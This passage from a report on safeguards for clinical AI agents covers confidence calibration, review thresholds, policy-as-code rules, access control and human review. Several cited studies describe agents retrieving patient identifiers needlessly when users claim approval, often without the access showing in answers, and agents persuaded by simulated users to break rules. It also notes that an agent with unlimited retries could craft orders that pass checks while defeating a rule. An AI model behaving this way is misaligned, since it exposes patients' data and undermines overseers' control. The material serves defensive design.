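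When the components were added one at a time for the smaller model, supplying the guideline raised AUROC, a measure of ranking quality, from 0.69 to 0.79. Adding up ratings step by step raised it to 0.85. The final regression, fitted on labelled runs, barely changed AUROC but cut the calibration error (ECE) from 0.22 to 0.04, which made the scores usable as probabilities.

The study tested weak agents on three diseases and deliberately included many wrong runs, and many errors still scored highly. With the larger model and further evidence for every case, 11% of the diagnoses in the higher-scoring half were wrong. Three clinicians who used the scores to review 50 runs rated the tool's usefulness at 4.67 out of 5, but the study did not test whether they found more errors with it than without it.

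Zhang and colleagues caution that guidelines may be flawed or outdated, so the score should complement a qualified person's judgment, not replace it. The regression can correct for a bad guideline only if the labelled runs include enough wrong diagnoses based on it.

### From a probability to a decision

Whether 0.95 is high enough depends on what an error would cost. If a conclusion is right with probability $p$, accepting it without review has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{error}}$. Accepting is the cheaper choice when this is below the cost of a review:

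$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{error}} < C_{\text{review}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1 - \frac{C_{\text{review}}}{C_{\text{error}}}$$

If avoiding one error is worth 10 reviews, $p$ must exceed 0.9 to justify skipping review. If it is worth 200, $p$ must exceed 0.995. The rule assumes that the reviewer would catch the error. If the reviewer would catch only some errors, review is worth less and the threshold is slightly lower.

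A 0.995 probability of being right is hard to reach, even with a good ranking of cases. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a small model diagnose 551 acute-care cases. They then hid the diagnosis and reasoning and prompted the same model to assess whether the evidence it had collected was sufficient for a diagnosis. In the half of cases with the highest sufficiency scores, 98.9% of the diagnoses were right (95% interval 96.9% to 99.6%). At that error rate, accepting all of these diagnoses without review saves money only if an error costs less than about 92 reviews.

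To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of accepted conclusions are wrong, a hospital would need about 600 accepted cases in a row without an error. GLEAN's regression used only 100 labelled runs, which is far too few for this.

How to weigh missed disease against unnecessary treatment is a matter of judgment. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of choosing between advanced and conservative surgery for an ovarian tumor. A common threshold for advanced surgery is a 10% probability of cancer, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each patient who needs one. Clinicians surveyed in different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. For AI agents that prescribe drugs, *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) found no majority among clinicians for any one party to set the threshold, although 59.5% chose some form of organization, such as a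 regulator or an independent clinical board. The same clinicians rated an agent with calibrated escalation as safer than one with uncalibrated escalation.

Once someone has set the threshold, ordinary code can apply it. Leaving the agent to weigh the costs is less dependable. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), telling the models about the costs affected their decisions only when they used extended thinking.

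### READY: testing a threshold on completed runs

A hospital also needs to know how much work a threshold would create and how many errors would remain. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure both, called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). The team, mostly from Scale AI, demonstrated it on the 750 audit cases of CliniCARE-Bench.

Each agent first completes every case without any human involvement. The software stores its verdict, its stated confidence and whether the verdict was right. For any threshold, the stored runs then show which verdicts the hospital would have accepted and which it would have sent to a reviewer. If $c$ is the share accepted, $a$ the share of those that are right, and $h$ the share of reviewed cases that end up right, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

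$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,h$$

The team did not have people review the escalated cases. It assumed that $h$ is 0.9, so no threshold could give a reliability above 90%.

Replaying stored runs in this way is valid only if the routing cannot affect what the agent did. That holds here because the agent finishes its audit before anyone decides whether to review it. It would not hold for an agent that places ten orders and has to wait for approval of the third, because a refusal or a question from the reviewer would change what the agent reads and orders afterwards, and the stored run doesn't include those changes. Chatrath and colleagues say that for such an agent, a developer has to run or simulate each policy from the start. They have not yet done this on a large scale, so their results apply to a verdict at the end of a task, not to a check on every write.

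The team selected the threshold on 375 cases and tested it unchanged on the other 375, to avoid choosing one that works only by luck. A system qualified only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability reached the target of 76%. The first two result columns below come from the selection half and the others from the test half.

| System | Right without review | AUROC of stated confidence | Sent to review | Reliability | Lower bound | Qualified |
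|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with every case reviewed |

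GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence was worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Across the 16 systems, accuracy and AUROC were essentially unrelated. Gemini 3.1 Pro used so few different confidence values that no threshold met the requirement without sending everything to review.

The comparison between systems is more useful than the reliability figures. With Sonnet 5, the formula gives $0.704 \times 0.837 + 0.296 \times 0.9 = 0.856$. The 0.837 is the accuracy of verdicts accepted without review, so about 16% of those verdicts were wrong. By the cost rule, accepting them without review is worthwhile only if an error costs less than about six reviews. When the team raised the target to 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a person.

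The results also depend heavily on how accurate reviewers are assumed to be. Averaged over all systems and targets, 53% of cases needed review if reviewers are right 90% of the time, and 76% if they are right 80% of the time. With reviewers at 90%, the share rose from 53% to 70% when a verdict counted as right only if the agent had taken no prohibited shortcut.

Stated confidence was consistently a weak signal of whether a verdict was right. "Yes" verdicts were right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 89%, while "medically ambiguous" verdicts were right 34% of the time with an average confidence of 80%. Chatrath and colleagues also tried a rule that sent every indeterminate verdict to review and applied the confidence threshold only to "yes" and "no" verdicts. They expected this to waste reviewers' time, but on average it required slightly less review, at 49% of cases. A hospital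 could use both the type of verdict and the confidence, although the type would stop being informative if indeterminate verdicts became more accurate.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose 5% of an agent's proposed writes are wrong, and a checker catches 70% of the wrong ones and passes 90% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 writes, 50 are wrong and the checker flags 35 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 correct writes. So 35 of its 130 flags, or about 27%, are right. If every flag blocks the write, that percentage is the checker's block precision.

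The low figure comes mostly from the base rate, the share of writes that are wrong. If half of the writes were wrong, 87.5% of the same checker's flags would be right, but if only 1% were wrong, under 7% would be. A test set like GLEAN's, with as many wrong runs as right ones, therefore makes flags look much more trustworthy than they would be for an agent that seldom errs. AUROC does not show this difference because it does not depend on the base rate.

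The checker in the example is still useful. Of the 870 writes it lets through, 15 (1.7%) are wrong, compared with 5% of all writes before checking. But reviewers will find nothing wrong in almost three out of four of the writes it flags. For half of the flags to be right at this base rate, the checker would have to pass 96.3% of the correct writes while catching 70% of the wrong ones.

### Single patients and changed populations

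Calibration is a property of a group of cases. If 100 diagnoses are each given a calibrated probability of 90%, about 10 will be wrong, but the score doesn't show which. Suppose 80 of the 100 patients have typical symptoms and 95% of their diagnoses are right, while the other 20 are frail and elderly and only 70% of theirs are right. In total, 90 of the 100 diagnoses are right, so the score is calibrated overall, but it is far too high for the elderly patients. A hospital would find this only by checking calibration separately for each group it cares about.

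A change in the mix of patients can make the checker's probabilities wrong even if the checker works as before. For example, a score might mean an 80% chance that a diagnosis is right in a population where half of the agent's diagnoses are right. If right and wrong diagnoses each still produce the same spread of scores, that score means about a 99% chance where the agent is right 95% of the time, and a 50% chance where it is right 20% of the time.

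A change of agent can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues fitted a checker to the larger model's runs, then used it on the smaller model's runs. AUROC stayed at 0.92, but ECE was 0.12, compared with 0.06 on the larger model's own runs. The reverse swap did not harm calibration in this way, so a hospital can't tell in advance whether a new model will need a new calibration.

Qiu and colleagues addressed the problem by requiring a local test before any diagnosis is accepted automatically. In 599 cases of acute abdominal pain, 96.7% of the higher-scoring half of the diagnoses were right, a slightly lower share than in the first set. No threshold passed the test for a set of cases from many specialties, where the agent was right less than half the time, or for liver-cancer records that lacked imaging results. Under their protocol, all of those cases go to clinicians.

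Even a well-tested probability applies only to the question it was calibrated on. In the amoxicillin case, the agent may be 99% likely to be right that the patient has pneumonia, and the order may match the guideline for pneumonia. But if the agent never opened the scanned letter, neither the diagnosis nor its probability will reflect the patient's earlier anaphylaxis.

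## Enforcing clinical and institutional rules before an action takes effect

An order can rest on sound evidence and a well-supported diagnosis and still break a rule. A hospital may require an allergy review before every prescription, bar billing staff from psychiatric notes, or reserve chemotherapy orders for oncologists. Developers often put such rules in the agent's instructions, where the model may miss them or a user may override them with a prompt. Policy-as-code instead expresses each rule as a short program that runs outside the model and allows or blocks a proposed action before it takes effect.

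### From a sentence to a program

Take the rule "no medication order before an allergy check". To make it executable, someone has to name the action it applies to, list the facts needed to judge that action, state the condition those facts must meet, and choose what happens if they don't. The sentence leaves much of this open, including who has to do the check, how recent it must be and what should follow if it finds an allergy. With some invented answers, the rule could become:

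```
WHEN the agent proposes a new MedicationRequest:

  if the order lacks a patient or a coded drug:
      BLOCK "incomplete order"

  review    = latest allergy review for this patient in the hospital log
  allergies = active entries in this patient's allergy list
  if the software cannot read the log or the list:
      BLOCK "allergy status unavailable"

  if there is no review, or it is more than 24 hours old:
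      BLOCK "review allergies first"

  if the drug belongs to a class in allergies:
      ESCALATE to a pharmacist

  otherwise:
      ALLOW
```

The original sentence doesn't mention 24 hours, so the hospital's clinicians would have to choose that figure. The rule sends a matching allergy to a pharmacist because it calls for judgment, as the patient may have since taken the drug safely. If the review is missing, someone only needs to do it. The patient with pneumonia has an empty allergy list, so this rule would allow the amoxicillin once someone had logged a review.

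The program also blocks the order if it cannot read the log or the list, which engineers call failing closed. It is easy to make a system fail closed as a whole but overlook a single rule that does not. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, published a set of rules for an agent working in a simulated patient record. Their system blocks every action if the program that evaluates the rules fails. But many of the rules also depend on a separate program that tracks the session. One rule forbids a write unless that program reports that the user has confirmed it, so a missing report blocks the write. Another rule is meant to keep the agent to one patient per session, but it forbids an action only if the program reports a second patient, so without a report it does not stop the agent from opening another patient's record.

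An agent can be given a chance to correct a blocked action. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) reports a simulation that compares rules alone with rules plus an LLM checker. In it, the software returns a rejected action with a short reason code, and the agent gets at most two attempts to correct it. A limit like this is sensible because an agent with unlimited attempts could eventually find a version of the order that passes the software's checks but defeats the purpose of the rule.

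### Rules about who may read a record

Reading a record changes nothing in it, but access needs rules too. In the United States, the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, requires hospitals to control who can see identifiable patient data. Neupane, Mittal and Rahimi (2025), in *Towards a HIPAA Compliant Agentic AI System in Healthcare*, propose attribute-based access control for this. It decides each request from the attributes of the person or agent asking, the data, the action and the circumstances. A subject $s$ may perform action $a$ on object $o$ only if every condition $\phi_i$ holds:

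$$\text{Authorize}(s,o,a) \iff \bigwedge_i \phi_i(A_s, A_o, a, E)$$

Here $A_s$ and $A_o$ are the attributes of the subject and the object, and $E$ describes the circumstances, such as the time of day. In one example, a cardiologist may read data with a sensitivity of up to 2 between 08:00 and 18:00. The system refuses any request that no rule allows. This protects privacy, but it would also deny access to a cardiologist treating an emergency at 20:00 unless the hospital had written a rule for that case.

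The design also ends a session when a risk score passes a limit, which might be 20 for a cardiologist. The score is the total sensitivity of everything read, multiplied by the number of reads. Three items of sensitivity 3 would score $9 \times 3 = 27$, so the cardiologist's session would end at the third item. Because the score grows roughly with the square of the number of items, a limit that seems high can still interrupt ordinary work.

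When the system allows access, it logs the event and can redact the text before the model reads it. Fixed patterns find identifiers with a regular format, such as Social Security numbers, and a small language model looks for names and other details in free text. The same process then runs on the agent's output. In a preliminary test on 500 notes with synthetic identifiers, the patterns alone found 67.3% of the protected items, the model alone found 89.8%, and the two together found 97.6%. Redaction can therefore miss protected items, whereas the access rule gives a fixed result.

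Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *A HIPAA-Compliant Architecture for Agentic Clinical AI Systems*, tested access control, two-stage redaction and an unalterable audit log in 107,800 runs on discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. They varied who had authorization, removed parts of the system in ablation tests, and measured how much protected information the system exposed or leaked and whether the output stayed clinically useful. According to the conference abstract's qualitative summary, the layers substantially reduced exposure, the output remained useful for authorized roles, and the protection held up under prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads.

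Keeping the output useful is probably the harder part, because redaction can remove clinical facts along with identifiers. In an example from the 2025 design, redacting a sentence that says John Smith, 55, was diagnosed with lung cancer in 2022 removes his name, age, the year and the diagnosis.

The location of the code also matters. *FastOMOP* (Moeller-Grell, Shenzhang and colleagues, 2026) puts its rules in the server that is the agents' only route to a research database. Each hospital can edit the configuration files that list permitted and forbidden operations. The server blocked all 20 adversarial queries in a test, but that is a small sample. If one such query in eight could get through, a test of 20 would still show no failures about 7% of the time. On ordinary questions, the system's reliability score was between 0.84 and 0.94, so a query that passes the rules can still return a wrong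 answer.

A person or agent with permission to see data may still have no need for it. HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard addresses this, although it exempts treatment and hospitals usually apply it by role. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, tested a stricter rule, under which an agent may retrieve names and other identifiers only if the task requires them. They gave five models a tool that returned identifiers and asked them clinical questions that could be answered without it. They also planted strings in the synthetic records to detect whether retrieved identifiers reached the final answer.

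Three of the models called the tool needlessly in 13.8% to 96.9% of trials under the loosest instructions and in 1.3% to 6.7% under the strictest. In about half or more of the needless calls under the strictest instructions, no identifier appeared in the answer, so anyone reading only the answer would have missed the access. These hidden calls occurred only when the user overrode the policy or claimed to have approval. Across the three stricter levels of instruction, these models called the tool in 43% to 76% of trials when the user claimed approval, compared with 0.3% to 1.3% when the user asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 never made a needless call, but at one level it skipped 15.4% of the calls that a task required.

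Lee and colleagues then tested checks at the action boundary on calls that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest instructions. As a checker, the same model let through 0.885% of 1,356 needless calls and blocked 1.253% of 3,832 necessary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 let through no needless calls and blocked 0.574% of necessary ones. A deterministic rule based on task type made no errors, but it used the same labels that defined which calls were necessary. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a rule is enough when the software knows the task type, and that a model is needed only to infer the user's intent from free text.

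Some access rules rely on what the agent declares. In the rules published by Mondl and colleagues, a request passes only if its stated purpose is "patient care". The agent fills in that field itself, so the rule does not verify why the agent is reading the record.

### How many rules can become code

Policy-as-code is of limited use if most rules are too vague to program. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of tool-using agents. Forty-nine stated no rules and relied on the agent's common sense. Another 19 gave only general goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the term. Five were unclear, and seven had rules precise enough to verify. Five of those seven set rules for everything the agent does, and each covers an agent with a narrow job, such as airline customer service.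 A clinical agent with a fixed set of tools is closer to these agents than to a general assistant.

The team then reviewed each rule in three benchmarks. MedAgentBench, the simulated record described earlier, had no safety policy, so language models wrote one. GPT-5.2 produced 50 rules from a description of the agent and its tools. An automated hazard analysis, which starts from possible harms and derives requirements to prevent them, produced another 5,138 candidates. Sampling and merging reduced these candidates to 38, for a total of 88 rules. The researchers set aside 31 because they were not requirements on the agent's behavior or were impossible with its tools.

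| Benchmark | Rules analyzed | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (airline customer service) | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench (in-car voice assistant) | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench (patient records) | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple methods were enough for 95% of the enforceable rules. The most common method checked the contents of a tool call, for example whether the person cancelling a ticket owns it. Others rejected output in the wrong format, used fixed code to ask the user for confirmation, or replaced the model's message with a standard text. Only five rules, all in MedAgentBench, needed more complex methods that track the order of events or the flow of information.

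Four kinds of rule were hard to enforce in code: rules about tone, rules against unsupported statements, rules that prescribe the course of a conversation, and rules that require common sense. For example, a rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it requires common sense. Code could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but it would then refuse customers who ask in other words.

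The 60% clinical share comes from a policy that language models wrote without expert judgment, so it may not apply to a real hospital's rules. Hong and colleagues regard their percentages as lower bounds because they may have overlooked other ways to enforce a rule.

### A violation rate of zero

Hong and colleagues wrote code for 23 of the 34 enforceable clinical rules. The benchmark already included one, and they left out the other ten because those required medical knowledge the team didn't have, such as the right dosage units for different drugs.

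GPT-5 ran in MedAgentBench with three sets of tools. The raw tools let the agent compose any GET or POST request. The typed tools offered eight functions with named fields, such as one for creating a prescription. The third set added the 23 coded rules to the typed tools. The agent's instructions always included the full policy. None of the 300 ordinary tasks was designed to provoke a violation, but in the 50 adversarial tasks a simulated user tried to persuade the agent to break a rule.

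| Tasks | Tools | Unsafe runs | Could not be determined | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Raw | 39.0% | 9.7% | 64% |
| Ordinary | Typed | 23.0% | 0.3% | 59% |
| Ordinary | Typed, with rules | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Adversarial | Raw | 78.0% | 4.0% | – |
| Adversarial | Typed | 62.0% | 4.0% | – |
| Adversarial | Typed, with rules | 0% | 0% | – |

The team counted violations without the rules in force by running the same code in a mode that recorded forbidden calls but let them proceed. When a rule needed information that the ordinary tools did not request, the software paused the run and had the model repeat the call with the extra field. If the agent could not supply the information, the run counted as unsafe, so the 39% and 23% include runs in which the agent may have done nothing harmful.

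The 0% violation rate follows from the design of the code rather than from measurement. The code refuses every call that breaks one of the 23 rules, so no such call can take effect as long as all calls go through it. Because the same code defines and prevents violations, a mistake in it would affect both. The figure also excludes rules that nobody coded, so a run that prescribed a drug in the wrong units would still count as safe.

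The agent completed more tasks with the rules than with typed tools alone (p < 0.01), though its gain over raw tools could be due to chance (p = 0.27). Hong and colleagues attribute the improvement to the error message, which names the broken rule and so lets the agent try again in a permitted way. A better model also breaks fewer rules. On the airline benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut unsafe runs from 52% to 20%, but left violations that a simple check would have prevented.

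### Translating a policy with a language model

Writing 23 rules by hand is slow, and a real hospital has far more. Mondl and colleagues at the AI company Sondera had a language model translate the same 88-rule policy into Cedar, an open-source language that Amazon Web Services released for writing rules about who may do what. Each Cedar rule permits or forbids an action under conditions that a person can read.

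In this method, Gemini 3 Pro receives the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the written policy, and drafts Cedar rules. A program then checks the draft for syntax errors, references to fields that don't exist, rules that can never apply, and contradictions. It returns any problems to Gemini 3 Pro for another attempt, up to three times. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules match the meaning of the original text, and its comments also go back to Gemini 3 Pro. The program's checks are exact, but the check on meaning depends on a model's judgment.

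The team used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to convert further checks from the code of Hong and colleagues' server, because the written policy did not contain them. They then replayed the agents' recorded runs through the finished rules. Among ordinary runs with at least one attempted write, the rules blocked all 89 with raw tools, 79 of 84 (94.0%) with typed tools, and 85 of 86 (98.8%) with Hong and colleagues' coded rules. In the adversarial sets, the rules blocked every run that contained a write.

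### What a block rate on replayed runs measures

The system blocked almost every ordinary run that writes to the record, which could mean either that nearly all of the agents' writes broke the policy or that the rules would stop legitimate work. The block rate cannot distinguish between these explanations because nobody judged whether each block was correct. A rule that refused all writes would have a block rate of 100%. Mondl and colleagues describe their test as measuring enforcement coverage, not whether the agent can still do its job, and the figures do show that the rules apply to nearly all writes. Checking whether the blocks are correct would require measuring block precision, the share of blocks that were justified.

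The team attributes the high rates to broader coverage and states that the share of runs blocked is consistently higher than the share Hong and colleagues counted as unsafe. With raw tools, however, the blocked share is lower, at 30.3% against 39.0% on all ordinary runs and 72% against 78% on adversarial ones.

This table helps to explain the blocks by giving counts for seven of the rules that fired most often across all the replayed runs, and for the allergy rule.

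| Rule | Times fired | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before a write | 416 | Written policy |
| Get confirmation of the exact content before a write | 416 | Written policy |
| Stop after a tool error | 346 | Written policy |
| Priority field of an order for a test or referral | 280 | Server code |
| Retrieve the patient's data before a write | 175 | Server code |
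| Do not backdate an entry without permission | 174 | Written policy |
| Do not repeat a failed write | 173 | Written policy |
| Confirm an allergy review before a prescription | 3 | Written policy |

The top two rules have equal counts because both check the same flag for whether the user has confirmed the write. After a refusal, an agent could have asked for confirmation and continued, but its actions in a recorded run are already fixed. Unlike the reviews in READY, these checks are meant to happen mid-run, so the replay probably overstates how many tasks the rules would permanently stop. In Hong and colleagues' live test, agents often recovered from a block.

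The confirmation flag also points to a weakness in the design. Cedar is stateless, so it evaluates each request without memory of earlier ones, but many clinical rules concern the order of steps, such as "no prescription before an allergy check". Mondl and colleagues handle this with the separate program that tracks the session. It reads the run so far and sets flags for Cedar, such as whether the last tool call failed or which patient the agent is working on.

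Cedar applies its rules exactly, but it cannot correct a wrong flag. The allergy-check flag turns on when an earlier user message matches a pattern with words such as "allergy", "reviewed" or "none". The low count for that rule could mean that users had usually confirmed the review, or that the pattern matches too easily. Words such as "rush" and "hurry" turn on another flag, which marks requests for urgency. Unless the pattern allows for negation, "no rush" would count as a request to hurry. Mondl and colleagues plan to add temporal logic, a formal way to state conditions on the order of events. A rule could then directly require a completed allergy check, but the software would still need a reliable record that the check took place.

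### Vague, mistranslated and conflicting rules

Some of the written policy could not be translated into usable code. Mondl and colleagues left out a rule against filling in details that the user had not supplied, because code cannot determine from the order alone which details the agent assumed. For the instruction to retrieve only what is needed, they substituted a limit of 50 results per query. That rule fired 139 times, but they chose the number 50 as a heuristic. It permits 49 irrelevant results but not the 60 blood-pressure readings an agent might need to show a trend. A phrase such as "use with caution in kidney disease" raises the same problem, since someone has to choose the laboratory value at which caution begins.

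A precise translation of a policy can also be wrong. The written policy allows an agent to mark an order "stat", the highest priority, if the user has asked for it. According to a comment in the published code, an earlier Cedar rule blocked stat orders even when the user had authorized them, and the team replaced it. A syntax check would not have found the error because the rule would have been valid Cedar, and the rule need not have contradicted any other. Someone who knows the policy has to read the rules, and a test set should include both orders that should pass and orders that should fail.

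Rules that make sense separately can conflict. If a privacy rule kept an agent from opening scanned letters and a pharmacy rule required it to read them before prescribing, the agent could never prescribe. Software can detect some such contradictions, but the hospital has to decide which rule takes priority. Kumar and Jha (2026) argue in *The Missing Layer* that the field has no shared vocabulary for such rules and no standard way to combine sets from different teams. In a hospital, those teams might include the pharmacy, the privacy office and an outside vendor.

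Code also keeps enforcing an old rule after the guideline behind it has changed. Kumar and Jha call for version histories, formal procedures for changing and retiring rules, and a responsible authority for each rule. The rules also need updating when a tool is added. Mondl and colleagues' rule set allows any action that no rule forbids, so a new tool would be mostly unregulated until someone wrote rules for it. Neupane and colleagues' system has the opposite default, so a new tool would be unusable until someone permitted it.

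### Which rules code can enforce exactly

Even a precisely stated rule may be impossible to enforce without error. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a November preprint, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove when a perfect guard can exist. They define a policy as a set $B$ of forbidden outputs, and a guard as a program that reads a prompt and an output and then blocks or passes the output. The guard is exact if it blocks every output in $B$ and passes every other. If the model can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if $B$ is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine for every text whether it belongs to $B$.

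If an algorithm decides $B$, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, if an exact guard exists, an algorithm can decide whether a given text is forbidden by searching for a prompt that can produce it and running the guard on the pair. Such a prompt must exist because the model can produce any text. The guard's output then shows whether the text is forbidden, so $B$ is decidable. If $B$ is undecidable, every guard must err on infinitely many texts, because a programmer could list finitely many errors as exceptions and obtain an algorithm that decides $B$.

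A rule against programs that would ever perform a harmful action is undecidable. For example, a program might run a calculation and delete a patient's record if the calculation finishes. Whether the program is harmful depends on whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every calculation. A guard that blocks all harmful programs must therefore also block infinitely many harmless ones.

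The theorem sets no minimum for how often a guard errs in practice, because even infinitely many errors can be rare if they fall on texts that hardly ever occur. The theorem also does not apply to outputs of limited length. The number of possible texts is then finite, so an exact guard exists in principle, although it may be difficult to build.

Many useful rules are decidable, however, and a second result from Amer and colleagues supports this point. They prove that a program that watches actions as they happen can exactly enforce a ban on specified actions, provided that it observes every action and can stop each one. A check at the action boundary works this way. It only needs to recognize a forbidden action when the agent proposes it, not predict what the agent will do. Comparing a prescribed dose with a limit takes one line of code, and Hong and colleagues found 93 enforceable rules,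 so such checks are not rare.

The reply works less well when the agent writes free text. Code can ensure that a discharge note has an author, a date and the right patient, but enforcing a ban on misleading notes requires judging what the note means. For such requirements, Amer and colleagues recommend that whoever writes the policy state a tolerated error rate, the conditions of use it applies to, and the kind of adversary the system must withstand.

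## Human review and the evidence needed to withdraw it

Hospitals send a person the cases that code cannot settle, such as a drug that matches an old allergy entry or a diagnosis whose probability is below the threshold for automatic acceptance. The person can be wrong too. If a share $e$ of an agent's proposed actions are wrong and the reviewer catches a share $c$ of those, the share of all proposed actions that are wrong and still go through is

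$$e(1-c)$$

If 50 of every 1,000 orders are wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of those, 10 wrong orders reach the pharmacy. The reviewer may also reject some correct orders, which delays treatment.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, lowers $c$. To measure this bias, researchers can randomly assign clinicians to receive correct advice, wrong advice or no advice on the same cases. If clinicians given wrong advice make more errors than those given none, the advice caused the extra errors. A hospital can estimate $c$ for its own reviewers by placing orders it knows to be wrong in a test queue. A reviewer might approve 98% of orders because the agent is very good or because the reviewer has stopped reading them, so approval rates can't replace this test.

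Clinicians also disagree with one another when no machine advises them, as they did when labelling claims for VeriFact. The READY calculations used an assumed accuracy for reviewers. Any claim that human review makes an agent safe also depends on how accurate the reviewers are, whether or not anyone has measured it.

### What a reviewer has to see

A reviewer who sees only the proposed order can judge whether it looks ordinary, but not whether it is right for the patient. She also needs to see the evidence for the order, with a link to each source, and any findings against it. She should be told which relevant documents the agent did not open and which checks the order has already passed. If the order changes an existing treatment, the current dose should appear beside the new one.

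In the amoxicillin case, a screen that reads "pneumonia, no allergies listed, amoxicillin" gives the reviewer little reason to withhold approval. If the screen also lists a letter from another hospital that the agent didn't open, the reviewer has a reason to look further. The software can flag the letter without interpreting its contents, by comparing the documents in the record with those the agent requested.

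The reviewing doctor also needs time. Physicians in the study by Croxford and colleagues took about 10 minutes to score one record summary, so a doctor who did nothing else could score about 48 in an eight-hour day. Baydili and colleagues argue that human oversight is most meaningful before an irreversible or high-consequence action, and much less so as a nominal final step.

### Why trust in an agent's reasoning is weak evidence

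A log of the agent's steps lets a reviewer follow how it reached its answer. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested how physicians respond to such logs. They collected 315 cases with medical images from licensing exams, specialty board exams and similar sources, each with one definite answer. OpenAI's o3 answered every case twice, once with tools such as literature search and image analysis and once without them. A third system, GPT-4o, answered without giving any reasoning.

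Three physicians from different health systems compared the two o3 traces without knowing which model was which, and chose the one they trusted. They preferred the trace with tools in 265 cases, or 84.1%. The most common main reason, given in 44.9% of those cases, was its citations of literature and guidelines. In one example, a young woman with poorly controlled asthma had a very fast heartbeat. The version without tools recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment. The version with tools also started with adenosine, but then looked up its safety in asthma, found that it can cause severe narrowing of the airways, and switched to the correct drug, verapamil.

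That example is not typical. The agent answered correctly in only 34.9% of cases (about 110), even though it could list up to five answers and a language-model judge accepted any list that contained the right one. So at least 155 of the 265 preferred traces (58%) led to a wrong answer.

The physicians did better when they ranked all three systems' final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. They ranked the agent's answer first in 154 cases. It was correct in 105 of these, which were nearly all of the cases it got right, so a first-place ranking was informative. But the other 49 answers, almost a third, were wrong.

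Yan and colleagues count the 49 cases as over-reliance, or 23.9% of the agent's wrong answers. This figure doesn't measure how often a physician would have acted on a wrong answer, because the physicians had to put one system first in every case, even when all three were wrong, and the study had no group that solved the cases without AI. The study does show that a physician can trust one system's trace more than the alternatives even when that system's answer is more likely wrong than right.

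This can happen because a trace contains only what the agent did. A physician can see that the agent cited a guideline and that each step follows from the last, but the trace won't show an important test result that the agent never looked up. Physicians can also trust a citation too much, since a genuine quotation may support only part of the claim beside it. The problem may be growing. Yan and colleagues chose o3, an older model, partly because the interfaces of newer models hide individual tool calls from the user.

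### Five levels of autonomy

The reviewer's importance depends on what the agent can do before she responds. Liu and Liu (2026) propose a five-level gradient in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a November viewpoint in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. The examples in the table are invented and concern a patient taking a blood-pressure drug.

| Level | Name | Example |
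|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software displays the current prescription and recent readings |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It recommends renewing the drug, and a doctor writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the renewal, and a doctor approves it before release |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It sends renewals that meet fixed conditions, with no approval for each one |
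| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It adjusts the treatment over months as the readings change |

A level applies to a specific action in a specific workflow, so one agent could send appointment reminders at A3 and prepare prescriptions at A2. Liu and Liu assign the level mainly by who has the authority to execute the action and whether a person authorizes each case.

Liu and Liu stress two boundaries. One is between A1 and A2, where the software begins to prepare actions that can be executed. The doctor then confirms an existing order instead of composing one, so automation bias can affect the order directly. Liu and Liu therefore require explicit and informed authorization for each case before release, which a click on "approve all" would not provide.

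When an agent moves from A2 to A3, it begins to execute actions without anyone approving them first. The reviewer's $c$ drops out of the calculation for most cases, so safety depends on the agent and the automatic checks. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also treats the step from advice to delegated execution as the critical one.

Liu and Liu want an agent to have a written scope of practice and a safety case before it moves up a level. The scope of practice records the agent's permissions and operating conditions, and the safety case links its authority to evidence from the place where it will work. They also propose withdrawing that authority if those conditions are no longer met. They don't treat A4 as the goal, since A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task. The gradient classifies systems but doesn't show that any of them is reliable,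 and nobody has yet tested whether independent raters would assign the same levels.

### Utah's prescription renewals

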